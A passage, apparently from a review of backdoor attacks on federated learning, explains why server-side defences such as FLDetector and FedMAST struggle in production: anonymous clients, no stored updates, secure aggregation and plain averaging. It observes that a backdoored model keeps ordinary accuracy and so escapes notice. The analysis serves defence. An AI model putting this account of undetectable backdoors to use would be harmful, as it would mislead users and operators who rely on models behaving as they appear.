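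The defender also faces practical limits. Phones take part anonymously, so the server cannot build up the record of each client that FLDetector and FedMAST need. The server keeps updates in memory only until it has combined them, and secure aggregation can prevent it from reading individual updates at all. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that production systems combined updates only by plain averaging.

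The comparisons by Dao, Neves and Lian and their colleagues are all simulations, and Shejwalkar and Mozaffari and their colleagues argue from estimated costs. None of them documents an attack on a real service. A lack of reported attacks would not by itself be reassuring, because a backdoored model keeps its ordinary accuracy, and an operator who noticed the backdoor would have no stored updates to trace it with.
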